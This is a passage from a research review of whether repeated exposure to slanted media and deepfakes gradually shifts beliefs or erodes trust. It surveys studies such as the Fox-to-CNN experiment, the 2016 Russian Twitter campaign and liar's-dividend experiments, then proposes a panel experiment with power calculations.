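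*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who repeatedly discussed misinformation with an AI. The share of the conversation in which they agreed with the AI did rise, from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% four weeks later, with most of the increase in the first two weeks. Signs of independent thinking stayed at about 6% to 7%. People may have grown more deferential, or they may have learned that the AI was usually right. Neither explanation applies to Ana's feed, where the clips come from accounts she has no particular reason to trust.

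### A month of the other side's news

In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, a network with very different coverage. CJR (2022) reports that they started from registered voters who watched at least 500 minutes of Fox and less than 30 minutes of CNN a month, and that 92% of the resulting sample called themselves Republicans. The 763 participants watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. According to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022), the researchers randomly chose 40% of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evening for almost four weeks in September. The researchers used weekly quizzes about the programmes to check that they were watching. This group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or about 23 hours in total, which is far more exposure than twelve short clips.

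Three days after the payments stopped, the CNN group differed from the others in several ways:

- They were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and more likely to support voting by post.
- They were more likely to believe that the Trump campaign was not taking proper precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies.
- They rated Trump and other Republican politicians less favourably.
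- They were more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Trump.

The shifts were mostly in beliefs about particular events and in attitudes to people the viewers already supported. The viewers came to trust Trump less and like Fox less, but they did not trust Biden or like CNN any more than before. Their attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed.

In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Picot describes the researchers' explanation, which they call partisan coverage filtering. Networks leave out information that would hurt their side, so viewers of different networks learn different facts. People who had heard little about American infection rates on Fox heard a great deal about them on CNN. On this account, the viewers learned something new, as Ana seems to about Cole, but unlike her they were mostly hearing about real events.

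Two months later, most participants had returned to Fox and to their earlier opinions. This was more than forgetting, because Fox was again supplying the old view for hours every week. Broockman and Kalla describe regular viewing as replenishing partisan beliefs. If they are right, a steady stream can maintain an opinion for as long as it runs, but the opinion does not become self-sustaining. That would count against the fifth claim, which requires the belief to last after the clips stop.

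The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers did not tell the CNN group to give up Fox, and Truth or Fiction reports that some of them recorded it to watch later, which would have weakened the effect. People who are paid to watch a channel may also feel that they ought to report having learned from it, which could have inflated the effect, but that pressure is a poor explanation for why some opinions moved and others did not. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Politics* as Broockman and Kalla (2025), *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

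### Fox News and its place on the dial

A one-month experiment cannot measure the effects of years of viewing. Economists have studied these effects by looking for accidental differences in how Fox News reached American homes.

Fox News started in 1996, and by late 2000 cable companies had added it in about 20% of towns. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared votes in 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had the channel. Towns were not randomly assigned to get Fox, so cable companies might have offered it first in places that were already becoming more Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan argued that the timing was close to arbitrary after adjusting for the towns' other characteristics.

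Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu's *Bias in Cable News* (2017) used the channel's number instead. People flicking through channels tend to stop at low numbers, so a town where Fox is channel 25 watches more of it than one where it is channel 65. If cable companies chose the numbers for reasons unrelated to politics, the number works much like random assignment. The researchers tested this with satellite television, where a channel's number does not depend on the town. If Fox had low cable numbers in places that already liked it, satellite customers there should also have watched more of it, but they did not. Among viewers who watched more Fox because of its lower channel number, an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by about 0.3 percentage points.

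That is a large effect for 2.5 minutes, but that figure is an average, and most households probably watched no more than before while a few watched a lot more. The effect is also on votes, which can change because people switch sides or because different people turn out. Other work suggests the channel may have changed views of political opponents most. PsyPost's *Scientists studied Fox News* describes research in which Fox viewers came to see Barack Obama as more extreme without necessarily changing their view of the Republican candidate, John McCain.

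These studies are the best evidence in this section that a long-term supply of slanted material can shift a population. They cannot show whether the shift grew with each year of viewing or appeared early and stayed. They also concern a professional channel that broadcasts all day, with presenters viewers choose to return to.

### The Russian Twitter campaign of 2016

The best evidence on a covert campaign comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts posing as Americans. The researchers surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans in April and October 2016 and just after the presidential election. With the participants' permission, they also looked up which posts from those accounts could have appeared in each person's feed. They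 found no link between this exposure and voting or changes in attitudes.

CSMaP's *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, a summary from the New York University centre that ran the study, reports that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures. The average person in that 1% therefore had about 230 times as many exposures as the average person in the other 99%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats and independents.

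For the first claim, the study shows that when platforms and personal choice decide who sees a repeated campaign, a few people see it constantly and nearly everyone else hardly at all. This uneven exposure also weakens the finding of no effect. The most exposed one per cent of the 1,500 people is only 15, and belief drift through heavy exposure could have happened mainly in them. With a group that small, a simple comparison would miss any effect much smaller than half an SD. The study is good evidence that the campaign did not change the views of a typical American on Twitter, but much weaker evidence about the heaviest users.

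Those heavy users may also have been unlikely to change their views. If the posts went mostly to strong Republicans, any that favoured the Republican candidate repeated what those users already thought. Stolen Faces may have had the same problem, if TikTok sent trade-war clips to viewers already worried about the trade war. Exposure to a post here means that it could have appeared in a person's feed, so the data do not show whether the person read it.

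The researchers did not treat their result as proof that the campaign failed, and cautioned that the Russian efforts may have had other effects (Trinity College Dublin, *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election*). People who had never seen any of the posts heard about the campaign for years afterwards.

### Decades of television

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the effect of a particular campaign. In the 1970s, George Gerbner and colleagues began to study how a lifetime of television affects people's picture of the world. Their cultivation theory holds that viewers gradually come to believe the real world resembles the one on screen. The standard example is crime. Television shows far more violence than most people ever experience, so heavy viewers should overestimate their chance of becoming a victim.

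*Audience Research*, from the Museum of Broadcast Communications, explains that the theory concerns what programmes of all kinds have in common, rather than the effects of "isolated fragments of the whole". Under the theory, a single police drama should not change viewers' beliefs, but thousands of hours of programmes that portray strangers as dangerous might. To test this, researchers usually ask people how much television they watch and what they believe about the world, then calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

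Across 406 samples collected since the 1970s, the average correlation between watching television and seeing the world as television portrays it is 0.107. Someone who watches one SD more television than average would be expected to be about 0.11 SD closer to television's view of the world, or 0.13 points on the five-point scale used for Ana. Viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation between people in these beliefs. The correlation has hardly changed in five decades, although television has changed a great deal.

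*Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) pooled 460 results from 66 samples and found a similar average of 0.123 for social media. The average was higher among younger people and lower where studies measured active use, such as posting. One difference from television is useful for thinking about deepfakes. On social media, exposure to specific kinds of content predicted beliefs better than general use did, whereas total television viewing predicted beliefs better than time spent on particular genres. This makes sense if two people who each spend an hour a day on TikTok see almost entirely different videos, and it suggests that a feed does not give everyone a shared picture of the world the way television once did.

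Both averages are correlations, and factors other than exposure could produce them. People in dangerous neighbourhoods may stay indoors, watch more television and reasonably expect more crime. Anxious people may prefer crime dramas. Researchers can adjust for income, age and neighbourhood, but not for factors they didn't measure. The television correlations were also larger in smaller samples, which may reflect selective publication, as with the illusory truth effect. Some of the 0.107 correlation is probably not an effect of television.

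Defenders of cultivation theory answer that the figure could equally be too low. Television may also have changed light viewers, who live among heavy viewers and talk to them. If it has moved heavy viewers by 0.5 SD and everyone else by 0.4, a comparison between the groups would show a difference of only 0.1 SD and miss four fifths of the effect on heavy viewers.

### Two readings of small effects

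One reading of this research is that long exposure does little. People seldom see a given message, most give it little thought, and any change in belief fades or is countered by a competing source. On this view, the chatbot and CNN experiments are consistent. The chatbot's users received too little persuasion to change their minds, while the CNN viewers received plenty and did change theirs, but reverted once they went back to Fox.

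The other reading is that the effects are real but these designs cannot detect them, for one of three reasons.

The effects of long exposure may build too slowly for an eight-week study to detect. Suppose that a message environment moves people by 0.0025 SD a week. After eight weeks they have moved 0.02 SD, which Velez and colleagues could not have distinguished from zero. After five years they have moved 0.65 SD, which is a large change. But the five-year figure assumes that people forget almost nothing. If only 90% of the shift survives each week, the total levels off at an unnoticeable 0.025 SD, however many years pass. The evidence on fading makes near-perfect retention unlikely for single messages, though it may be more plausible when people hear the same thing from many sources.

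The effects of long exposure may be concentrated in a few people. If a campaign moves 1% of people by a full SD and nobody else, the average effect is 0.01 SD, which no study in this section would have detected. In a town of 20,000 adults, that is 200 people, enough to decide a close vote for deputy mayor. The Twitter data show that exposure can be this uneven, but we lack evidence that heavy exposure changes the people who get it. The chatbot experiment found no larger effects among people with more predicted openings, but even they had fewer than two persuasive conversations each.

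Or the effects may be too widely shared, as cultivation theorists argue. This explanation is the hardest to test by comparing individuals, but it can be tested by comparing places. If a medium changes everyone in a place, then places that get it earlier, or get more of it, should diverge from the rest. The Fox News studies found this pattern, although the differences were under one percentage point of the vote.

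Which reading fits a deepfake campaign depends partly on whether other people see and discuss the clips. If Ana sees them alone and nobody mentions them, her case resembles that of the chatbot's users. If her neighbours also see them, discuss them at work and repeat the story of Cole and his friend to people who have never opened the app, the rumour reaches both viewers and non-viewers, so comparing the two groups in her town would understate the campaign's effect.

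## Do repeated fakes create false beliefs or general distrust?

Most of the field studies tested whether people moved towards the message they kept hearing. Repeated fakes could instead lead viewers to reject the message and also stop believing real footage. Suppose the local paper reveals that several of the clips of Cole are fake. A month later, a genuine recording shows another councillor taking an envelope of cash. The clips have not changed what Ana believes about Cole, but because of them she dismisses the recording as another fake.

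This rival prediction bears on the third and fourth of the five claims. If viewers grow more suspicious with every clip, each new clip should change their beliefs less, and the changes would stop accumulating. Researchers have tested parts of the prediction, mostly with a single fake or accusation. Nobody appears to have tracked how doubt grows over weeks of exposure to fakes.

### How doubt could spread to real footage

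According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people accept what they see and hear unless something makes them suspicious. Learning that a clip was fake gives them a reason for suspicion, and they may then be suspicious of the next clip too.

Suspicious viewers often mistake real footage for fake. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants recognised only 64% of the genuine videos and took the rest for AI. They knew some of the videos were AI-generated, so they were probably more suspicious than people scrolling through a feed. Someone who has just read about fake videos would be in a similar position.

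Politicians and others can exploit this doubt. In 2019 the law professors Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains by calling genuine evidence fake. This benefit should grow as fakes become more common. Suppose Cole always denies fake recordings and denies genuine ones half the time. Before the campaign, Ana assumes that 1% of clips of him are fake, so when he denies a clip, she should put the chance that it is fake at about 2%. After the paper's report she assumes that 50% are fake, and the same denial should raise her estimate to 67%. A campaign intended to ruin Cole could therefore help him dismiss a genuine recording if he later steered a contract to a friend.

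Public figures already make such denials. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, mention a Spanish foreign minister who dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and an American mayor who called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes". Both cases date from 2017, the year the word "deepfake" appeared, so the tactic did not need AI. According to the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, Tesla's lawyers later argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks on self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes.

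### What one fake does to trust

Research on deepfakes and trust largely starts from a 2020 British experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick. Their article *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes the danger as a spiral in which fabricated content makes people uncertain, uncertainty makes them distrustful, and distrust makes them cynical and careless about what they share.

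The experiment used a well-known video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. BuzzFeed made it as a warning about deepfakes, and the video reveals halfway through that the actor Jordan Peele is doing the voice. The researchers randomly assigned 2,005 people to watch the whole video or one of two cuts that ended before the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever used that insult.

| Answer | 4-second cut | 26-second cut | Full video with reveal |
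|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (fooled) | 14.9% | 16.4% | 16.9% |
| Don't know | 35.1% | 36.9% | 27.5% |

The cuts left more people unsure than the full video did, but they did not fool more people. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale. Multiplying that by the 8.5-percentage-point rise in uncertainty gives a drop in trust of only 0.015 points. Uncertainty was not randomly assigned, so people who doubt most things may have both answered "don't know" and reported less trust, although the researchers adjusted for how much people had trusted such news beforehand. Everyone saw some version of the deepfake, so the experiment can't show how seeing one compares with seeing none. It is good evidence that a deepfake can confuse people, but only weak evidence that the confusion lowers their trust in news.

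Learning that one has been fooled seems to matter more. Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025), in *After Deception*, gave 951 Germans a real or fake news item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and later told those who had received a fake that it was fake. These participants then rated media as less credible, whichever format they had seen, while the ratings of those who had seen real items did not change. Confidence in telling real from fake fell even among people who had seen only real items, perhaps because the questions alone made them doubt themselves.

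On this evidence, Ana would become distrustful only if somebody exposed the clips, because she has no reason to be suspicious while she believes them. Undetected fakes should therefore mostly produce false beliefs, while exposed fakes should mostly produce distrust. But the deepfakes of Pelosi and von der Leyen hurt their reputations even among viewers who doubted the videos.

### When someone calls real footage fake

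An accusation can also discredit genuine footage. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a real video of the EU politician Frans Timmermans talking about climate policy. Some then read an invented fact-check that either accused the video of inaccurate claims or called it a deepfake made by the "climate lobby". Others read the fact-check three days later, and a comparison group never saw one.

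Both accusations made the genuine video less credible, and the effect lasted at least three days. They also reduced its credibility when made three days after the video. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much. Support for the climate policy discussed in the video did not change.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Two groups that had seen the same material by the end of the first session differed significantly in how credible they found the video, which suggests that the groups were not fully alike from the start. Three days is also a short time, and the study measured doubt about one video, which people could have without becoming more distrustful in general.

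It is less clear whether a politician gains by making the accusation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Schiff and colleagues presented real political scandals and added a response they had written for the politician. Some responses stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents. When people read about the scandal, both kinds of false claim won the politician more support than silence or an apology did. When people watched a video of it, the claims mostly did not increase support, although blaming opponents did in one study. The claims did not generally reduce trust in the media.

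Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that dismissing genuine evidence as fake can work for video too. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, with an allegation that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake, both invented by the researchers.

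| Average rating | After apology | After deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, politician A (1 to 7) | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, politician B (1 to 7) | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video seems manipulated, politician A (1 to 7) | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Video seems manipulated, politician B (1 to 7) | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Trust in the media, politician A (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 2.95 |
| Trust in the media, politician B (1 to 5) | 2.94 | 2.94 |

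The differences in leadership ratings are large, but comparing the lie with an apology exaggerates the lie's benefit, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. Without a group that read no response, it is impossible to tell how much the claim helped and how much the apology hurt. Believing that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point average gain. The differences in trust were too small to distinguish from chance. People who thought the video was fake did trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but that could be because distrustful people suspect more videos.

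Repetition may also explain why the two sets of experiments got different results. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of the videos Schiff and colleagues used were somewhat familiar to participants, and familiarity makes material seem truer. If so, repetition could protect genuine footage as well as fakes, because people who have often seen a real recording would be harder to convince that it is fake. Grohmann and colleagues also leave open whether a politician who keeps calling videos deepfakes gains more each time or loses credibility. Cole would be telling the truth about all twelve clips, but nobody knows whether residents would believe his twelfth denial more than his first.

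### Losing trust without changing beliefs

False news can lower people's trust in the news without changing how they judge individual stories. In two experiments reported in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024), 2,735 Americans rated headlines, of which between 17% and 83% were false. Those who saw more false headlines came to trust the news less, but they rated the accuracy of individual headlines no differently. Their ability to tell true from false did not change, although they became more overconfident about it. These were written headlines, so the result may not carry over to video.

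Lower trust does not necessarily drive people away from reliable sources either. *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante et al., 2025) describes an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German news outlet. Half tried to pick out the AI-generated picture in each of three pairs, while the others saw only real pictures. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports that the task lowered trust in news by 0.1 SD, including trust in the outlet. Yet daily visits to the outlet's site rose by 2.5% immediately afterward, and five months later it had kept 1.1% more of its subscribers. Readers who worry about fakes may value a careful newspaper more, even if they trust it slightly less.

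Distrust can also be selective. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports experiments in which coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print. If Ana reacted to the fakes in the same way, she would turn from her feed to the local paper, where she could learn that Cole had done nothing wrong.

### Why surveys cannot settle the cause

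Surveys reach people in their ordinary lives, but they usually measure how many fakes people think they have seen. Labarre and Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,003 American adults during the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 after it. In both surveys, people who reported seeing more suspected synthetic campaign material had less confidence in elections. *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility* (2025) likewise links perceived exposure to deepfakes with cynicism about the media, on the reasoning that deepfakes make people less sure what is real.

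Perceived exposure can differ greatly from real exposure. Suppose two people see the same 100 political clips, five of them synthetic, and both spot all five. The first wrongly suspects 10% of the 95 genuine clips and reports about 15 fakes. The second wrongly suspects 36%, the error rate in *Synthetic Realities*, and reports about 39. A survey would record more than twice as many fakes for the second person, although both saw the same five. If the second person is suspicious by temperament and therefore doubts elections too, the survey data will show the link that Labarre and Christoffersen found even if the fakes had no effect.

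A third factor could also produce the link between fakes and distrust. Someone who follows commentators who call elections rigged may also hear from them that fakes are everywhere. Or fakes could make a person distrustful while distrust makes that person see more fakes. A survey that questions each person only once cannot separate these explanations.

*Misinformation in action* (Ognyanova et al., 2020) combined repeated surveys with records of people's online behaviour, rather than relying on their own reports of what they saw. Exposure to fake news was associated with lower trust in mainstream media across party lines. But people who already distrust mainstream media may seek out sites that publish fake news, and only random assignment can rule out that explanation.

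### Telling the two outcomes apart

An experiment could randomly assign people to see a series of fakes or unrelated clips, then ask everyone about the specific accusation, about true items on other subjects and about the media. In Ana's case, the possible results would look like this:

| Outcome | Belief that Cole steers contracts | Belief in genuine clips on other subjects | Trust in the media |
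|---|---|---|---|
| False belief only | Higher | Same | Same |
| General distrust only | Same or lower | Lower | Lower |
| Both | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Lower trust in principle | Same | Same | Lower |

The last row shows the pattern that Altay and colleagues found with headlines. A researcher who asked only about trust would mistake it for general distrust, and one who asked only about Cole would see no effect.

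Unrelated false items are useful too, because people who have become better at spotting fakes should doubt those and still believe the genuine ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short lessons helped people recognise fake images without making them more sceptical of real ones. As in the study of the Pelosi videos, the researchers should ask their questions without mentioning deepfakes.

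Researchers also have to ask the same people whether they believe the accusation and whether they trust genuine footage. Suppose that, out of 100 viewers, the clips convince 30 that Cole is corrupt and lead 30 to doubt genuine footage. About nine people will show both effects if the two are unrelated, but all 30 could if they go together, and the group averages would be the same either way. Those 30 would be the hardest to help, because they would believe the accusation and also doubt a genuine recording that cleared him.

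## How could gradual influence be measured?

Researchers could combine deepfakes, small steps and a long wait afterwards in a panel experiment, a randomised experiment in which they question the same people several times. Nobody has run the design below, but most of its parts come from experiments that worked. It replaces the accusation against Cole with an invented claim that harms nobody.

### A harmless claim

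Suppose researchers make up an electric kettle, the Pellin, and hire an actor to play its chief engineer. With his consent, they make a series of deepfakes of him. In an early clip, the engineer seems to mention that the company tested the kettle's electricity use in a warm room. Some clips later, he seems to say that most kitchens would use a little more than the label states. In the last, he seems to admit that the true figure is double the label's. The series builds up as Cole's does, but nobody can buy a Pellin, so nobody can lose money or a reputation over it.

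Experiments on repetition have successfully used invented products. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) wrote 240 claims about brands such as Yabu and Sentis, named by software that generates word-like nonsense. They asked 61 people whether each claim sounded more like advertising or a scientific study, and used 120 that sounded equally like both. Repetition made these claims seem truer, as it does with trivia. At the end, the researchers told participants that the brands were fictional.

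*Is Seeing Believing?* used an unknown presenter and a politically neutral topic for a similar reason, so that viewers could not judge a video by what they already knew or felt. One of its experiments also shows why all the clips must be equally well made. In it, 365 Americans watched a lesson about viruses, either as an actor had recorded it or with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Visible and audible flaws in the deepfakes made the message less credible, although people learned about as much from them as from the original recording. If the small-step clips had more glitches than the others, researchers could mistake the effect of poor editing for an effect of small steps. A separate group should therefore rate the quality of every clip before the experiment starts.

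A harmless claim has a disadvantage, because small steps should help most when the final claim is far from what people accept, and few people have firm views about an imaginary kettle. All participants could therefore first watch a clip in which an invented laboratory praises the accuracy of the Pellin's label. This would give them a belief for the later clips to weaken, though a weaker one than loyalty to a politician. So even if small steps made no difference to beliefs about the kettle, they might still affect beliefs about Cole.

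### Six groups over twelve weeks

Once a week, each participant receives a link by phone, much as Fazio and colleagues sent trivia by text message. It opens five short clips, four of which are about other invented products and are the same for everyone. The fifth depends on the group to which chance has assigned the person:

| Group | Weeks 1 to 11 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No clips | Unrelated clips | Unrelated clip |
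| One clip | Unrelated clips | Full admission |
| Same clip | Full admission, identical every week | The same clip again |
| Varied clips | Full admission, in new words and settings | Full admission |
| Small steps | Milder remarks that grow bolder | Full admission |
| Text | The small-step remarks, in writing | Full admission, in writing |

Every group spends the same amount of time on the study. Everyone except the no-clips group sees the full admission in week 12, so differences among the groups that see it cannot come from some people having seen it more recently. The researchers should make twelve versions of the admission and randomly assign one to each person in the one-clip, same-clip and small-steps groups. Otherwise, one unusually convincing clip could produce the whole result.

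Until week 12, the one-clip group sees exactly what the no-clips group sees, so researchers can combine the two groups when they analyze the earlier weeks. In the chatbot trial, Velez and colleagues did this with the people who were waiting for an open conversation, which made their estimates more precise.

After week 12, everyone answers questions about the kettle, and again one, four and twelve weeks later. The comparisons bear on the five claims as follows:

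| Comparison | Question it answers | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| One clip and no clips | Does a single deepfake change belief? | Third |
| Same clip and one clip | Do further exposures add anything? | Fourth |
| Varied clips and same clip | Does variation make repetition more effective? | Fourth |
| Small steps and one clip | Do eleven milder clips make the admission more believable? | Fourth |
| Small steps and varied clips | Is it more effective to build up to the admission than to make it every week? | Fourth |
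| Small steps and text | Does video add anything to the words? | Third and fourth |
| Each group and no clips, at the later surveys | How much of the change is left? | Fifth |

Comparing small steps with one clip comes closest to Ana's case. Both groups see the same last clip, so any difference in their beliefs must come from the eleven before it. If the two groups end up with the same beliefs, the milder clips had no effect that lasted until week 12.

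The experiment does not test the first claim, that clips reach the same person repeatedly, because the researchers deliver the clips and pay people to open them. It provides some evidence on the second claim, that people take the clips in, because the page can record how long each clip played and a short quiz can check what people remember.

Researchers should carry out the later surveys whatever the first one shows. Velez and colleagues saved money by cancelling their follow-up, but they lost the chance to detect any effect that grew later. In the study of repeated climate messages, the advantage of three messages over one appeared only after a week, so a team that stopped after the first survey would have missed it.

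Besides belief, the surveys should ask how believable the clips were, how much people like the company, and whether they trust genuine clips on other subjects, because repeated fakes can affect each of these separately. They should also ask how wrong the company's conduct seems, because Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) found that repetition softened this judgement in the text-message experiment on corporate misconduct reported in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*.

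### Asking about belief without changing it

Judging truth early on can weaken the effect of repetition, so asking everyone each week whether the label is accurate could reduce the gradual change it is meant to track. Bell and colleagues also found this with their product claims. Repetition made the claims seem truer to 527 people who had only read them at first, but made no reliable difference to 519 who had rated their truth.

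Rating statements for truth can protect people against the effect of repetition, but that protection can fade within days. In the 1977 experiment, participants rated truth in every session and still came to rate repeated statements as more true. Weekly questions would therefore probably weaken the effect without removing it, but nobody knows by how much.

Researchers can measure gradual influence by asking different people at different times. A random half of each group answers no question about the kettle's label between the start of the series and the end of week 12. The other half answer one question each, in week 3, 6 or 9. If the two halves give different answers at the end, asking the question has had an effect. This design gives less precise estimates for the weeks in between. In a group of 1,568 people, about 261 would answer in each of those three weeks, which is enough to reliably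 detect a difference between two groups only if it is at least about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The wording of the question at the start also matters. Asking "Does the Pellin use twice as much electricity as its label states?" would show the accusation to everyone, including the group that is never supposed to see it. "How accurate is the Pellin's energy label?" measures nearly the same belief without stating the accusation.

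Participants still need a task that keeps their attention on the clips. They could sort the clips by topic, as participants did in the month-long trivia study by Henderson and colleagues, because that does not require a judgement about truth. Those participants chose the right topic 91% of the time, and repetition influenced the more accurate sorters about as much as the others. Asking how interesting each clip is would be riskier, because the question could imply that the clip is true.

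### When people guess the purpose

By the sixth week, some people in the same-clip group will wonder why they keep seeing the same engineer. They might give the answer they think the researchers want, or resist because they feel manipulated. Either reaction would distort the comparison with the varied-clips group, where the repetition is less obvious.

To make the study's purpose harder to guess, the researchers can repeat some of the unrelated clips in every group, so that repetition alone doesn't reveal it. After the final survey, they can find out who guessed. To avoid giving too much away early, Henderson and colleagues first asked people what they thought the study was testing, then whether they had noticed any repeated statements, and finally why they thought the researchers had repeated them.

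The main result should include everyone, even participants who correctly guessed the study's purpose. Those who guess are probably more suspicious than average. If 40% of the same-clip group and 5% of the varied-clips group guessed, removing them would take far more suspicious people out of the first group than the second. The two groups would then no longer be comparable, even though people were randomly assigned to them. A separate analysis can show whether those who guessed answered differently.

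### When people leave

People who drop out can cause the same problem. Suppose the clips change nobody's mind, and in both the no-clips and same-clip groups half the people rate the accusation 2 out of 5 and the other half rate it 3. Both groups average 2.5. If 30% of the people who chose 2 in the same-clip group then leave because the repetition irritates them, and nobody else leaves, that group's average rises to 2.59. This 0.09-point rise is nearly twice the 0.05 points that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

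Equal dropout rates make bias less likely but don't rule it out, because sceptics could leave one group and believers the other. Velez and colleagues therefore compared both how many people stayed in each group and who they were. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, and those who answered were similar across the groups on 20 characteristics measured beforehand.

Payment can keep people in a study. Henderson and colleagues paid for the first two sessions only after the second and added a bonus for finishing all four. They expected to lose 5% to 10% of participants between sessions but lost only about 3% each time. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned only people who had taken part in a four-week trial period. This removes those likely to leave early but makes the sample less typical. Of the voters they emailed, only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Among those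 they assigned to groups, 51.5% were registered Democrats, compared with 39.3% of all registered voters in the three states.

### When people don't watch

Suppose the researchers assign 1,000 people to the one-clip group but only 600 play the clip. Afterwards, the whole group believes the admission 0.06 SD more on average than the no-clips group. This difference is the intent-to-treat effect, which is calculated by comparing everyone according to their assigned group, whether or not they watched.

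Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share of people the clip reached gives an estimate of its effect on the 600 viewers. If the 400 who did not watch did not change their minds, the viewers must have moved by an average of 0.06 ÷ 0.6 = 0.10 SD. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. Comparing the viewers directly with the no-clips group could mislead, because people who open every link may be more trusting or more interested in kettles than those who don't, and the no-clips group contains both kinds.

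The calculation depends on two assumptions. Being assigned to a group must affect people only through the clips they watch, and nobody may watch only when assigned not to. Whether the first assumption holds depends on how "reached" is defined. If it meant watching all twelve clips of a series, someone who watched eight would count as not reached, although those eight might have changed their mind. The division would then exaggerate the effect. Defining "reached" as watching at least one clip avoids this, but it treats a person who saw one clip the same as a person who saw twelve.

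Dividing does not make the evidence stronger, because it increases the margin of error along with the estimated effect. In the chatbot trial, it doubled both. The intent-to-treat effect is closer to what a campaign achieves across its whole audience, while the effect on those reached is better evidence on the third claim, that a clip changes the belief of someone who sees it.

### How many people the experiment needs

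Two groups of n people differ a little by chance, even if the clips do nothing. In SD units, the typical size of that chance difference is √(2/n). Researchers usually want at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the real effect to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the typical chance difference. If d is the effect in SDs, then

n = 2 × 2.8²/d² ≈ 15.7/d².

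Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people:

| Effect to detect | People per group | All six groups | Per group if a baseline measure explains 75% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 2,352 | 98 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,568 | 9,408 | 392 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,272 | 37,632 | 1,568 |
| 0.034 SD | about 13,600 | about 81,400 | about 3,400 |

The last column shows what researchers gain from measuring opinions beforehand. They can subtract the part of each person's final answer that earlier answers predict, which leaves less random variation to hide the effect. If earlier answers explain 75% of the variance in final answers, the experiment needs only a quarter as many people.

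Adjusting for earlier answers and other baseline information cut Velez and colleagues' margin of error to less than half of what a simple comparison of averages would have given, which means it removed roughly three quarters of the variance. Even so, their trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.05 SD or larger. They would have missed a true effect of 0.034 SD about two times in five.

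A baseline measure would help less in the kettle experiment. People's opinions of basic income were already fairly stable when that trial began, but nobody has an opinion of a Pellin before the study. A baseline could still measure how readily a person believes product claims in general, which might explain about 20% of the variance. Detecting 0.034 SD would then take nearly 11,000 people per group, not 3,400. Using a harmless invented claim therefore requires a larger sample, as well as making the study less realistic.

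Several other factors raise the numbers:

- If a fifth of the people leave, the researchers must start with 1,960 per group to finish with 1,568.
- If only 60% of people watch, an effect of 0.1 SD on viewers becomes 0.06 SD across the group, and the number needed rises from 1,568 to about 4,400.
- Six comparisons at a 5% risk each give roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the risk for each comparison to keep the total at 5% requires about half as many people again.

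Velez and colleagues paid $2 for each weekly session and $10 for the final survey. At those rates, 12 sessions and the final survey would cost $34 per participant. Six groups of 1,568 people would cost about $320,000, not including later surveys, recruitment, staff and making the clips. With less money, the researchers could keep only the no-clips, one-clip, varied-clips and small-steps groups and still test whether small steps work better than the other three.

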